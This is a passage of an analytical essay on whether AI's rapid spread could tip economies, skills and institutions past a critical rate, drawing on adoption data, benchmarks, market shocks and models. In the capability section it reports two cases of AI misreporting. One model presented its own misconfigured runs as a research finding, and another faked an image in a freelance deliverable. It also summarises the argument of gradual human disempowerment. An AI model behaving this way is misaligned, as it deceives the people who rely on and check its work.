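In Battu's model, AI's effect on skill depends on the sign and size of α. If AI leads people to explore more, α is negative and faster adoption would be better for skill. With α = −0.1, for example, full AI use raises the skilled state from 0.954 to 0.987 and lowers the boundary from 0.046 to 0.013.

Even when α is positive, full AI use pushes exploration below the critical 0.5 only if α exceeds 0.35, given Battu's other parameter values. With a smaller positive α, AI makes people somewhat less skilled but cannot tip them out of the skilled state at any level of use. Nobody has measured α for a real occupation, and it probably varies with how people use the same system.

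The school experiment in Park and colleagues' table points in that direction. Students with unrestricted GPT-4 did worse on the later exam, but students whose version gave hints instead of answers did not. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) describes similar findings for programmers. Those who delegated whole tasks lost conceptual understanding, while some other ways of working with AI preserved it. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 people, worked solutions from ChatGPT produced learning gains of 17 percent, compared with about 2 percent for people who got no help.

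These studies suggest that the design of an AI tool can matter more than how much people use it. They were mostly short, though, and a person who keeps learning over a few sessions might still lose skill over several years.

The form of the growth term matters as much as α. If γ is less than 1, regeneration is strongest when skill is low, and Battu notes that skill then recovers smoothly. Damage from AI use would be graded, with no boundary and no hysteresis. Battu proposes an experiment that could help distinguish graded damage from damage with a boundary and hysteresis. Randomly chosen teams would reach the same final level of AI use by different routes, then be tested without AI on unfamiliar problems, and some would be retrained. If only the current level of use matters, the teams should perform alike. Making some routes fast and others slow, and including teams of beginners, would also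 test whether speed matters where Battu's equation implies it should.

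## How fast AI is spreading and what shocks it has brought

To use the models of jobs and skills described above, we need to know how fast AI is arriving. The speed depends on whether we measure what AI can do, how many people and firms use it, or how far they have reorganised their work around it, and these speeds differ by a factor of ten or more.

### What AI can do

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, such as floor plans, animations and data analyses, well enough for a paying client to accept the work. Human evaluators compare each result with what a paid professional delivered for the same project. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the test in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. By mid-2026 the best score was 15.8 percent, according to *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*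 (Center for AI Safety). In November 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported a best score of 41.3 percent.

Some of this rise may come from better setups for the agents. In the mid-2026 tests, each agent had up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent criticised its work until the second agent approved it or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 for most models and $150 for the top scorer. Such improvements also benefit buyers of AI, so they belong in a measure of the driver, but the index doesn't separate them from progress in the models themselves.

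Other tests of AI capability give very different results. Tawil (2026) reports in *The AI Labor Debate* that in March 2026 expert judges rated GPT-5.4's work as good as or better than a professional's on 83 percent of a set of office tasks. The best score on the Remote Labor Index at that time was 4.17 percent. Anyone who treats AI capability as a driver therefore has to say which tasks they mean.

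In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI on the work of their own research organisation. The two best models met 65 percent of the criteria for an employee's work, yet the organisation would have rejected or revised every piece they produced. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. In a follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that the newest models did not meet the standard either.

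Hong and colleagues had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because AI usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. The organisation now partly automates that step. Work that is almost good enough still needs a person to check and repair it, so a small improvement can greatly increase how much work people hand over. If many tasks are just short of the standard, steady progress in capability could cause a sudden rise in adoption. Such a steep response to the driver would not in itself be tipping.

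### How many people and firms use it

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) found in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* that nearly 40 percent of American adults under 65 used generative AI within about two years of ChatGPT's release. The internet reached about 20 percent two years after its first mass-market product, and the personal computer took three years to reach 20 percent. At work, generative AI spread about as fast as the personal computer had.

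Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17 to 20 percent of U.S. firms used AI, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Larger firms use AI more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on a supplement to the same Census Bureau survey, finds that 18 percent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey of individuals in which about 41 percent said they used generative AI for work in November 2025. Some of them may use it without their employer reporting it.

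The official series on AI adoption breaks in November 2025, when the Census Bureau stopped asking whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). Adoption was about 9 percent in mid-2025 on the old question, and much of the apparent doubling by the end of the year may come from the new wording. Allen finds that adoption grew 68 percent in the year to September 2025 on the old question alone. A Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, cited by the trade publication TechInformed, puts adoption on the new question at just over 21 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

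That figure was close to what firms had expected six months earlier. In 2023, they had expected the share of AI users to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by only 14 percent. So adoption has become easier to predict over short periods, which gives firms and workers some time to prepare.

### Putting the speeds on one scale

In the logistic equation that Levy Yeyati uses for adoption, ln(a/(1 − a)) rises by κ every year. Two readings of a are therefore enough to estimate κ, provided that a eventually reaches 100 percent.

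Electric power in factories is a useful comparison because it required firms to reorganise. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) describes how American factories first used electricity to turn the shafts and belts that steam engines had driven. The large gains came once each machine had its own motor and managers could rearrange the whole floor. Electric motors supplied under 5 percent of factories' mechanical power in 1900, almost two decades after the first central power stations opened, and about half by 1920.

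The published figures give these estimates:

| Measure | Change | κ per year | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index, October 2025 to November 2026 | 2.5% to 41.3% | 3.2 | 1.4 years |
| US firms using AI, around December 2025 to May 2026 | 18% to 21% | 0.46 | 10 years |
| Electric share of US factory power, 1900 to 1920 | 5% to 50% | 0.15 | 30 years |

The estimate of κ for firms is rough. It would be 0.30 if the first reading were 19 percent instead of 18, and about 0.6 if only half of all firms ever adopt AI. Growth of 68 percent a year on the older question implies a κ slightly above 0.5, which is of the same order of magnitude.

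These values for firms all lie within the 0.3 to 0.6 range that Levy Yeyati gives as a calibration target. But that model tracks completed automation, whereas the Census Bureau counts a firm as a user even if AI only drafts its advertisements. If firms take longer to reorganise around AI than to start using it, as they did with electricity, the right κ for job losses is lower than the one for firms. It could be higher if AI agents can take over whole jobs with little reorganisation.

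### The case for slow diffusion

The best-known argument that AI will transform the economy slowly is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) by Narayanan and Kapoor. They describe four stages: inventing new methods, developing products, first using those products, and making the wider changes in organisations and laws that make the products valuable. Each stage has its own speed limit. A new model can reach millions of people overnight, but a hospital still has to establish that it is safe, change its procedures and settle who is liable for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect major economic and social effects to take decades.

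They also warn that the number of users can overstate how much AI is used. In 2024, 40 percent of adults used generative AI, but most of them used it rarely, so it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours.

Tawil describes a wider group who share this view and adds two of their reasons. First, they say AI is still unreliable, and even if it is right 99 percent of the time, someone may have to check all of its work. Second, they expect AI to fail at many complex, lengthy tasks for at least another decade, based partly on the score of 4.17 percent on the Remote Labor Index.

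That last reason is less convincing now, because the score rose about tenfold in the eight months after March 2026. The Center for AI Safety also found no tendency for AI to fail more often on projects that take people longer, which is evidence against length being the main obstacle.

The argument that checking slows adoption has held up better. When the Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge, the judge accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, and only someone who opened the 3D model would have noticed. As long as people have to do such checks, the time they have for checking limits how fast firms can hand work to AI.

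Using AI well also takes practice. Anthropic (2026) reports that people who have used Claude for longer attempt more valuable tasks and succeed more often. Part of the difference could be because people who succeed early are more likely to keep using it.

There is less evidence on reorganisation itself. Tawil cites a Stanford study in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 percent relative to other workers, though economists dispute how much of the fall was due to AI. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, finds that demand is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and more hours. Based on the Remote Labor Index, one would expect freelance work to be harmed first, so this is some evidence that clients are changing the kind of freelance work they buy before they stop buying it.

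So far, Narayanan and Kapoor have been more accurate about adoption than their allies have been about capability. Their argument does not depend on AI improving slowly. But the estimate that firms will take about ten years to go from 10 to 90 percent adoption is shorter than the "decades" they predict, and it comes from a period when AI failed at most freelance projects.

### How long people and laws take to adjust

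Many displaced workers find a job within a few years, but fewer find one as good. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that about 66 percent of people who lost long-held jobs between 2021 and 2023 were working in January 2024. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) followed experienced workers in Pennsylvania who left struggling firms. In the sixth year after leaving, they still earned about 25 percent less than they otherwise would have.

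Adjustment is slower when many people have to adjust at once. Davis and von Wachter found in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011) that men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of earnings when national unemployment was below 6 percent, and 2.8 years when it was above 8 percent. This is direct evidence for the kind of congestion that Levy Yeyati assumes, but two averages are not enough to show a critical rate.

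Training for a new occupation commonly takes months to a few years. The US programme for workers displaced by trade supported courses of up to 130 weeks. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) compared applicants to the programme whose cases went to more and less lenient investigators, which makes admission close to random. Those admitted earned about $50,000 more over ten years than those turned down, but by the end of that period their annual earnings were no higher. The skills they learned may have lost their value as the economy changed, although other explanations are possible.

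Laws vary more than one might expect:

- California's SB 53, on the safety of the most capable AI models, took about a year from its introduction in January 2025 to its entry into force in January 2026. A broader bill had failed in 2024, so the whole effort took nearly two years.
- Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits of large AI developers. The governor signed it in July 2026, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the audits start in 2028, about a year and a half later.
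- The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. The original date for most rules on high-risk systems was August 2026, more than five years after the proposal, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a further delay.

ChatGPT appeared while European legislators were still negotiating, and they had to add rules for general-purpose models that the proposal had not foreseen. This is a case of a moving equilibrium. However, not all of the delay between signature and enforcement reflects slow institutions, because some of it is meant to give companies time to comply.

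### Driver and adjustment side by side

| Who has to adjust | What is changing, and how fast | How long adjustment takes |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers | Firms' use of AI, up about 7 percentage points a year | Up to 2.5 years for training; earnings still 25% lower in the sixth year |
| Regions that lose an industry | The same | More than a decade after the China shock |
| Legislators | AI's success on freelance projects, from 2.5% to 41.3% in a year | 1 to 5 years from proposal to enforcement |

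In the linear tracking model, if adoption rises by 7 percentage points a year and rules take 1.5 to 5 years to catch up, the rules will suit a level of adoption about 10 to 35 points below the current one.

This lag does not give a critical rate, because none of the studies above measured how large a gap each institution can withstand. Earning 25 percent less for six years seriously harms displaced workers, but the labour market may still be far from a basin boundary, and may not have one.

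The ratio also depends heavily on the choice of driver. For a legislator with a two-year adjustment time, AI capability moves from 10 to 90 percent in less than one adjustment time, while adoption by firms takes about five. Capability may be the right driver for rules on dangerous uses, because a single capable user can cause harm, but it is the wrong driver for unemployment, because AI displaces workers only after it is deployed.

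The adjustment times in the table are not relaxation times either. They come from large, mostly one-off changes, and Davis and von Wachter's result suggests they would lengthen if displacement became widespread.

### A precedent from 2010

The measurements so far concern steady change. Judging the danger from shocks also requires knowing how large and frequent they are, and whether they hit many firms at once. Automated trading was an early example of how software can amplify a shock.

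On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by nearly 1,000 points, about 9 percent, and regained more than half of the loss before the close. The official US account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, gives a central role to one investment firm's order to sell 75,000 futures contracts. The firm's algorithm aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and quickly sold them to each other, which raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster.

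The same firm had made a sale of similar size within the previous year. That time, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May, and the market did not crash. The two sales resemble a test for a rate effect, because they were similar in size but differed in speed. The test isn't clean, though, because worries about Greek debt had already unsettled the markets by 6 May, and the firm had taken prices into account in the earlier sale. US prosecutors later charged another trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing deceptive orders that contributed to the crash.

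The market's own safeguards helped end the crash, as an automatic five-second halt in futures trading was enough for prices to stop falling. Prices fell a long way but ended near where they began.

### When AI news moves markets

Share prices have fallen sharply several times after news about AI. In May 2023, shares in the homework-help company Chegg fell 48 percent in a day after its chief executive said that ChatGPT was slowing its customer growth. On 27 January 2025, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17 percent, losing nearly $600 billion in value, as investors reacted to a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In early February 2026, shares in Thomson Reuters fell about 16 percent in a day after Anthropic released a tool for legal work.

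There is a good case for attributing these falls to AI. Chegg itself named AI as the cause, and in the other cases the timing and the particular shares that fell suggest that investors were reacting to AI news. But prices moved because investors changed their expectations about AI, which did not require any AI system to malfunction or even trade.

Nvidia regained more than two fifths of its loss the next day, but Chegg's shares did not recover, because ChatGPT remained available. In the theory's terms, Nvidia's fall looks like a shock, while Chegg's was the point when a lasting change in the driver became visible. For the economy as a whole, one company's decline can be ordinary competition.

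### Borrowing and shared exposure

The Bank of England is more concerned about how companies pay for AI. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank's estimate that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of bonds for AI in 2026. That is over twice the 2025 amount and about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

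The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, describes this financing as increasingly complex, circular and opaque. Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chipmaker's products. If demand for AI then falls short of expectations, both companies lose at the same time. The report concludes that trouble in one area is increasingly likely to spread to others.

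A short calculation shows why links between firms matter so much. If 100 equally large firms each suffer random shocks with variance 1, and any two shocks have correlation c, the variance of the average shock is

1/100 + (99/100)·c.

With independent shocks this is 0.01. With a correlation of only 0.1 it is about 0.11, even though no single firm's shocks have become larger. The noise intensity for the whole system is then about 11 times as high, and the waiting time in Kramers' formula depends exponentially on noise intensity.

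The Bank has not measured such an increase. It bases its warning on how the financing is structured and on firms' shared use of the same technologies and providers. It attributes only part of the year's volatility to AI, and lists war in the Middle East and concern about government debt among the other causes. Existing weaknesses amplified some market moves, but these spread little from one market to another, and the British financial system coped.

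### Twice as many software flaws

The rise in recorded software vulnerabilities is much clearer. According to *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, by the French technology site Clubic, the count for 2026 passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

A rise in recorded flaws is not in itself a shock, since most of these flaws existed before anyone found them and maintainers can fix the ones they know about. But the share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent, so twice as many recorded flaws means twice as many exploited ones, roughly 1,400 instead of 700. The count does not measure how much damage they caused.

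Repairing flaws is the bottleneck. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes VulnCheck's review of a public list of flaws that Anthropic's AI had found. The list marked 217 as fixed, while maintainers had received reports of another 4,866. A backlog grows once arrivals exceed capacity, as in the retraining model with a fixed number of places. Here, though, AI may also increase capacity, because it can write repairs as well as find flaws.

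### Are the shocks getting worse?

Among these records, only the count of software flaws shows a clear increase in frequency, and it measures weaknesses rather than damage. The falls in share prices are too few to show a trend, and people remember the dramatic ones. The most plausible way AI is raising the risk is through correlation, because companies now depend on the same models, chips and lenders, but this is also the hardest to observe before a crisis.

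Several things have dampened the shocks so far. Investors bought Nvidia's shares again, maintainers have fixed some flaws before attackers used them, and British banks hold capital against losses. Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026) reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee kept a 2 percent capital buffer while warning that linked shocks had become more likely. Banks can draw on such a buffer in a crisis instead of cutting their lending.

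AI has not caused a financial crisis in the four years since ChatGPT's release, but this is weak evidence of safety. If such crises occurred at random at a constant rate of R per year, the chance of four years without one would be e^(−4R), which is above 5 percent for any R below 0.75. The record is therefore compatible with any average rate from zero to about one crisis every 16 months.

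## The argument that AI's speed is a tipping risk

AI is spreading faster than many workers and legislatures can adjust, and some writers infer that it could tip society into a different state. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest this possibility as an application of their model. Ritchie and colleagues name the economy among the systems that fast-changing conditions keep far from equilibrium, although they model only an ecosystem, an ocean current and a power grid. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) goes further and predicts that advanced AI will bring a tipping point for existing institutions and values.

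That prediction rests on analogies to the 2010 flash crash, the financial crisis of 2007–08, supply chains during the pandemic and a 1983 false alarm in the Soviet nuclear warning system. According to the argument, speed and tight coupling had removed the frictions that kept each system stable. But the false alarm did not start a war, and only the flash crash offers even a rough comparison with a slower change of similar size. The cases are evidence that fast, tightly coupled systems can fail, but not that such systems have a critical rate.

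A stronger version of the argument has to meet the definition of rate-induced tipping. It needs five premises:

1. Present economic and political arrangements form one of several self-sustaining states.
2. AI shifts the conditions on which these arrangements rest.
3. The shift is large enough to create basin instability. A good state still exists under the new conditions, but today's arrangements lie outside its basin.
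4. The shift comes faster than the critical rate.
5. AI does not speed up society's adjustment by as much as it speeds up the shift.

If all five premises are true, society tips, although the same change would have been safe if it had happened more slowly. The first premise is slightly stronger than the theory requires, because a system with only one stable state can still make a long and damaging excursion, as the peat soils do. But society would eventually return from such an excursion, and people who make this argument fear that it would not return.

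### Several self-sustaining states

The most direct evidence concerns political systems. In *Inferring Stochastic Dynamics Reveals Atypicality and Irreversibility in Social Change*, Bae, Shimao and colleagues (2026) fitted an equation with a pull and a random term to records of democracy, inequality and income per person in 148 countries from 1992 to 2022. At high incomes, the fitted pull leads towards either a high or a low level of democracy, and countries in between change more erratically. At low and middle incomes, it leads towards a single region with moderate democracy and fairly high inequality.

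So the premise has some support for rich countries, but the method pools all countries into one equation. Lasting differences between countries, such as oil wealth, could produce two clusters even if no country could move from one to the other. The hollows may also be shallow. When Bae and colleagues simulated the United States 1,000 times from its 1992 position, the outcomes for 2022 covered a wide range of democracy and inequality. Either chance can change a rich democracy greatly in 30 years, or the pooled equation exaggerates how much any one country varies.

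The clearest economic candidates for tipping are poverty traps, which *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026), a review, describes as stable states that are much harder to leave than to enter. The review also repeats the complaint that research on social tipping uses the term too freely. In a simulation in *Phase Transitions in Economic Inequality* (2026), some runs settle at low inequality and others at high inequality under the same tax strength. This shows that two states are possible in principle, but it provides little evidence on whether a real economy has them.

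Other work describes society quite differently. In *Near critical interior dynamics in a model of state society interaction* (2026), continuous adjustment keeps the state and society in balance, and the forces restoring it are weak. The equations allow either side to dominate or both to collapse, but the paper does not treat these as relevant long-term outcomes. *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026) argues that an economy may be permanently turbulent without being close to a critical point. The premise could still hold in that case, because a system can move around within a basin without settling, but the basin's boundary would be harder to find.

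The premise would have good support if a temporary shock split a set of similar countries into two groups and one group never returned to its earlier state. If countries under similar conditions converged regardless of their starting points, that would count against it. For now, the premise is plausible for the political systems of rich countries and speculative for "present arrangements" as a whole.

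### The conditions that AI changes

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of what present arrangements depend on. People control their economies and governments partly through explicit means, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work, both kinds of control weaken. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies, for example, has less reason to care what wage earners want. Losses in one area can then spread, because whoever has economic power can use it to shape politics and culture.

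The labour market shows early signs of change. *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a dashboard that tracks 4.6 million American workers. In occupations exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 is shrinking by more than 4 percent a year, while the labour market as a whole looks calm. However, the five competing measures of exposure differ most on the jobs people worry about most, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers.

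*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) models how AI could change inequality, and whether the change lasts depends on what AI becomes. If AI remains a tool, inequality rises at first and then falls back towards its earlier level. The same happens, perhaps more slowly, if AI fully automates only some essential tasks. If transformative AI arrives, inequality necessarily increases, though it might fall again among humans who kept a separate economy.

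This premise is the easiest of the five to test. A lasting fall in labour's share of income, or in governments' dependence on wage taxes, would support it. A dip followed by a recovery would count against it. It is also the best supported of the five, if it means only that AI changes these conditions to some extent.

### Large enough, and in the right direction

The claim of basin instability has the least support. A large shift isn't enough to cause basin instability. In the tilted fold, the boundary could overtake the old stable state only because the stable state and the boundary moved in the same direction. The two generally don't move in the same direction in the models of AI that have two stable states.

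*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) models a local economy in which each firm chooses between keeping a human team that works with AI and automating much of the team's work. Firms that keep their teams earn more from each customer but pay more in wages. Workers spend part of those wages locally, so each firm's choice affects demand at the other firms. If most firms keep their teams, demand is high enough to pay for them, but if most automate, demand falls and the remaining teams become unaffordable.

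With fixed wages, and with a full team's payroll as the unit of money, a firm's gain from keeping its team is

G(x) = κ·M(x) − d,

where x is the share of firms that do so, M is the size of the market, d is the share of the team that automation replaces, and κ is how much more a firm with a team earns per unit of demand. Better automation lowers κ. As an example, suppose that d is 0.55, that workers spend half of their wages locally, and that other spending in the market amounts to 1.5 payrolls. M is then 2 when every firm keeps its team and 1.725 when every firm automates. If firms respond only to current profits, the basin boundary x* is where G is zero:

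| Advantage of human teams κ | Basin boundary x* |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 39% of firms |
| 0.29 | 62% |
| 0.28 | 87% |
| below 0.275 | none: all firms automate |

This economy has two self-sustaining states, and AI moves the boundary between them. Speed alone cannot tip the economy out of the state in which every firm keeps its team, because that state stays at x = 100 percent, inside its own basin, until it disappears. AI could improve overnight from the first row to the third without tipping the economy. The danger is a static threshold at 0.275, below which the economy tips no matter how slowly AI reached that point.

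Battu's model has the same property for skilled people, and Park and colleagues' model has it for people who have full skill and delegate nothing. Levy Yeyati's model has no second basin. Of the models of adjustment and skill described earlier, only the general one by Vasconcelos and colleagues has basin instability from equilibrium, and they did not fit it to any real institution.

Public finance is a possible example of basin instability in a society. A government that depends on wage taxes might do well in an automated economy if it taxed capital instead. But if wages fell suddenly, it might run out of money before it could change its tax system, and lose the administrative capacity to do so. Suppose it could function indefinitely with at most 10 percent of its revenue missing. If this government behaved like the model by Vasconcelos and colleagues with an adaptation rate of 1, an instant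 loss would tip it only if the loss exceeded about 24 percent.

An estimate like that for a real government, along with a forecast of a larger loss, would be evidence for basin instability, but nobody has produced one. Cases of institutions rebuilding after they suddenly lost much of their revenue or purpose would be evidence against basin instability.

### Faster than the critical rate

The fourth premise depends on the third, because without basin instability, a society that starts in equilibrium may have no critical rate to exceed. The fourth premise must also specify a particular shift, because a larger shift usually has a lower critical rate. Nobody has estimated a critical rate for an economy or a government.

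Even the speed of the shift is in dispute. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that people have adopted AI unusually fast, but that its effect on the whole economy has been hard to find. Firms may be integrating AI slowly, or they may be in the early stage of an investment that pays off later.

The premise is more plausible if the forces that restore political balance are weak, as in the model of state and society, because recovery is then slow. In the sliding landscape, the recovery rate is k = 2√μ and the critical speed is μ, so the critical speed equals k²/4. A system that recovers half as fast can follow a change only a quarter as fast. The exact relationship depends on the shape of the landscape, but slow recovery is a reason to expect tipping at lower speeds.

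The best test would compare regions that reach similar levels of AI use at different speeds. If the premise is right, damage should jump above some speed and persist after adoption levels off. If damage instead rises steadily with speed, speed probably has only a graded effect.

### Whether AI also speeds up adjustment

AI may help institutions keep up. In the model by Vasconcelos and colleagues, the mismatch under steady change is the speed of change divided by the adaptation rate, so if AI multiplies both by ten, the mismatch stays the same.

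Public institutions seem unlikely to speed up equally, because AI can shorten only some of their work. Suppose a law takes 18 months, half for research and drafting and half for hearings, negotiation and votes. If AI makes research and drafting ten times faster, the law still takes 9.9 months, which is less than twice as fast.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes the related argument that people cannot always leave the challenges of rapid AI progress to future AI systems. Forethought, which published the paper, explains that some challenges will arrive before AI can safely help, and that people can improve slow institutions only by starting beforehand. But the paper also lists better collective decision-making among the opportunities AI could bring.

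The premise is therefore more convincing for legislatures than for firms, which can often reorganise without anyone else's approval. It would be less convincing if there were evidence that agencies using AI had shortened the whole process from proposal to enforcement, not just the drafting.

### Adoption is not an outside driver

People decide whether to adopt AI, but the argument treats adoption as something that happens to society. *The partial adoption trap* (2026) models how trust, costs and professional culture can leave AI stuck at partial adoption in health care. Public resistance and labour opposition could slow adoption elsewhere. If society slows adoption whenever it starts to cause harm, a forecast based on a fixed adoption path will exaggerate the danger.

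The reply is to make adoption part of the state and treat the capability and cost of AI as the driver. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) takes this approach. If x is the share of people who have adopted AI, its equilibria satisfy

x(1 − x)(b_a − b_h + Γx) + m(1 − 2x) = 0.

Here b_a and b_h are the basic payoffs with and without AI, Γ is how much more attractive AI becomes as others adopt it, and m is the rate of spontaneous switching in both directions. Solving for b_a gives a curve whose slope is

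−Γ + m[1/x² + 1/(1 − x)²].

Two stable states can exist only if the slope is negative for some x. The bracket is smallest at x = ½, where it equals 8, so this requires Γ > 8m. Feedback from society therefore doesn't rule out tipping, and it makes tipping possible if people adopt AI mainly because others have.

But the reply weakens the argument in another way, because measured adoption speeds are no longer speeds of the driver and can't be compared directly with a critical rate. As b_a rises, the low-adoption state moves up and the boundary moves down until they merge, so if x is the only thing that changes, speed alone cannot tip a population out of the low-adoption state. A slow response in people's skills might change that.

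AI capability is mostly an outside condition for a single country, but not for the world as a whole, because investment and regulation affect how fast AI improves.

### Does resistance grow or fade?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, contain only feedback that makes things worse and leave out people who organise and fight back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Today's examples include strikes over AI in the creative industries, hunger strikes, and attempts to poison training data. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier workers.

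Jedlička is right that these accounts need stabilising feedback, but every stable state has some, including those that can tip. Tipping depends on whether the feedback strengthens or weakens as society moves further from its present state. In the linear tracking model it keeps strengthening, which rules out tipping, whereas in the fold it weakens past the halfway point.

Jedlička expects people to resist more as they lose more. Kulveit and colleagues expect protest to become less effective, because a strike puts little pressure on an employer who no longer needs the strikers, and a government with automated security forces has less to fear from a revolt. Both could be right at different stages. Resistance could grow at first and then become less effective, which would create a basin boundary. The historical cases fit either view, since the direct impact of machine-breaking was, as Jedlička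 acknowledges, often short-lived.

Resistance can also come too late. A standard equation for delayed feedback is

dx/dt = −k·x(t − τ),

in which society reacts to the disturbance x as it was a time τ ago. The disturbance dies out only if kτ is less than π/2. With a response strength of 1 per year, a delay of one year produces swings that fade, and a delay of two years produces swings that grow. *A Delayed Generalized Lotka–Volterra Model for Threshold Instability and Structural Recognition* (2026) reports a simulated collapse when stabilising feedback is weak and late. But the simulation strengthened the destabilising feedback at the same time, so it can't show how much of the collapse came from the delay.

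Jedlička proposes that people may react abruptly to advances in AI that they only expect. A "social singularity" is a break in society that people cause by acting as if a great leap in AI were already certain. The break could stop AI development, or provoke a crackdown that protects that development.

Banerjee and Wang's model contains an economic version of this. Firms that can reorganise only now and then have to guess what others will do. With fixed wages and free switching, their conditions imply that fear of automation can fulfil itself whenever the share of firms with human teams is below

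x*·(r + 2ρ)/(r + ρ),

where r is the discount rate and ρ is how often firms can reorganise. If r is 5 percent a year and firms reorganise every two years on average, this is about 1.9 times x*. In the example above with κ = 0.29, that is more than 100 percent. Firms could all start to automate because each expects the others to, even though every firm still has its team and current profits favour keeping it. Optimistic expectations would be equally self-fulfilling.

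The model doesn't determine which expectation prevails unless one adds random shocks to the whole economy. With those shocks and almost instant reorganisation, firms end up automating whenever x* is above one half. News of rapid progress could shift expectations, so speed may matter here even without a critical rate. Faster reorganisation also increases the danger, because the multiplier rises from 1 towards 2 as ρ grows. In Banerjee and Wang's illustrative figures for professional services, highly autonomous uses of AI fall in the range where both outcomes are possible, while less autonomous uses fall outside it.

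Jedlička concedes that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before any revolt, and warns against survivorship bias. The fact that societies recovered from earlier technological upheavals does not prove that they will recover from the next one.

### A worse state without tipping

Suppose AI gets slightly better every year and each improvement makes it sensible to rely on people slightly less. Human influence then declines smoothly because the equilibrium itself is getting worse, and society never falls behind it.

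This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues describe. Their account does not depend on a sudden jump in AI capability, and they call the resulting loss of human influence "effectively irreversible". On their account, people would probably still lose their influence if the same change happened more slowly, because the incentive to replace them would be the same. A slower change would give people more time to build other protections, but would not prevent the loss by itself.

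Kulveit and colleagues separately claim that a culture that changes quickly may lose its existing balance sooner and have less time to develop "antibodies" against harmful ideas, and that AI may outpace the rules meant to control it. These are reasons to think faster change is worse, and some might involve a critical rate. But Kulveit and colleagues leave open whether disempowerment has thresholds or tipping points at all.

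An outcome can therefore be permanent and catastrophic without being a case of rate-induced tipping, so rejecting the tipping argument does not answer this argument.

### What the economists' statement claims

In July 2026, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham released a short statement called "We Must Act Now". More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, had signed it at its release, and nearly 2,000 people had signed two days later, according to Axios' *Top economists' AI warning* (2026). The signatories warn that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. They mention large-scale job displacement as a risk and higher living standards as an opportunity, and call for research, incentives and institutions that steer AI towards complementing people.

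The statement is about the size and speed of change. It includes no critical rate, no second stable state and no suggestion that the harm would be irreversible. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's press release, *We Must Act Now* (2026), Korinek says that steam, electricity and computers gave societies decades to adapt, while AI may give them only a few years. Agrawal adds that it is not predetermined whether AI raises living standards broadly or concentrates wealth. But these two outcomes need not be two stable states under the same conditions, because different policies could lead to different outcomes even if the economy has only one stable state under each policy.

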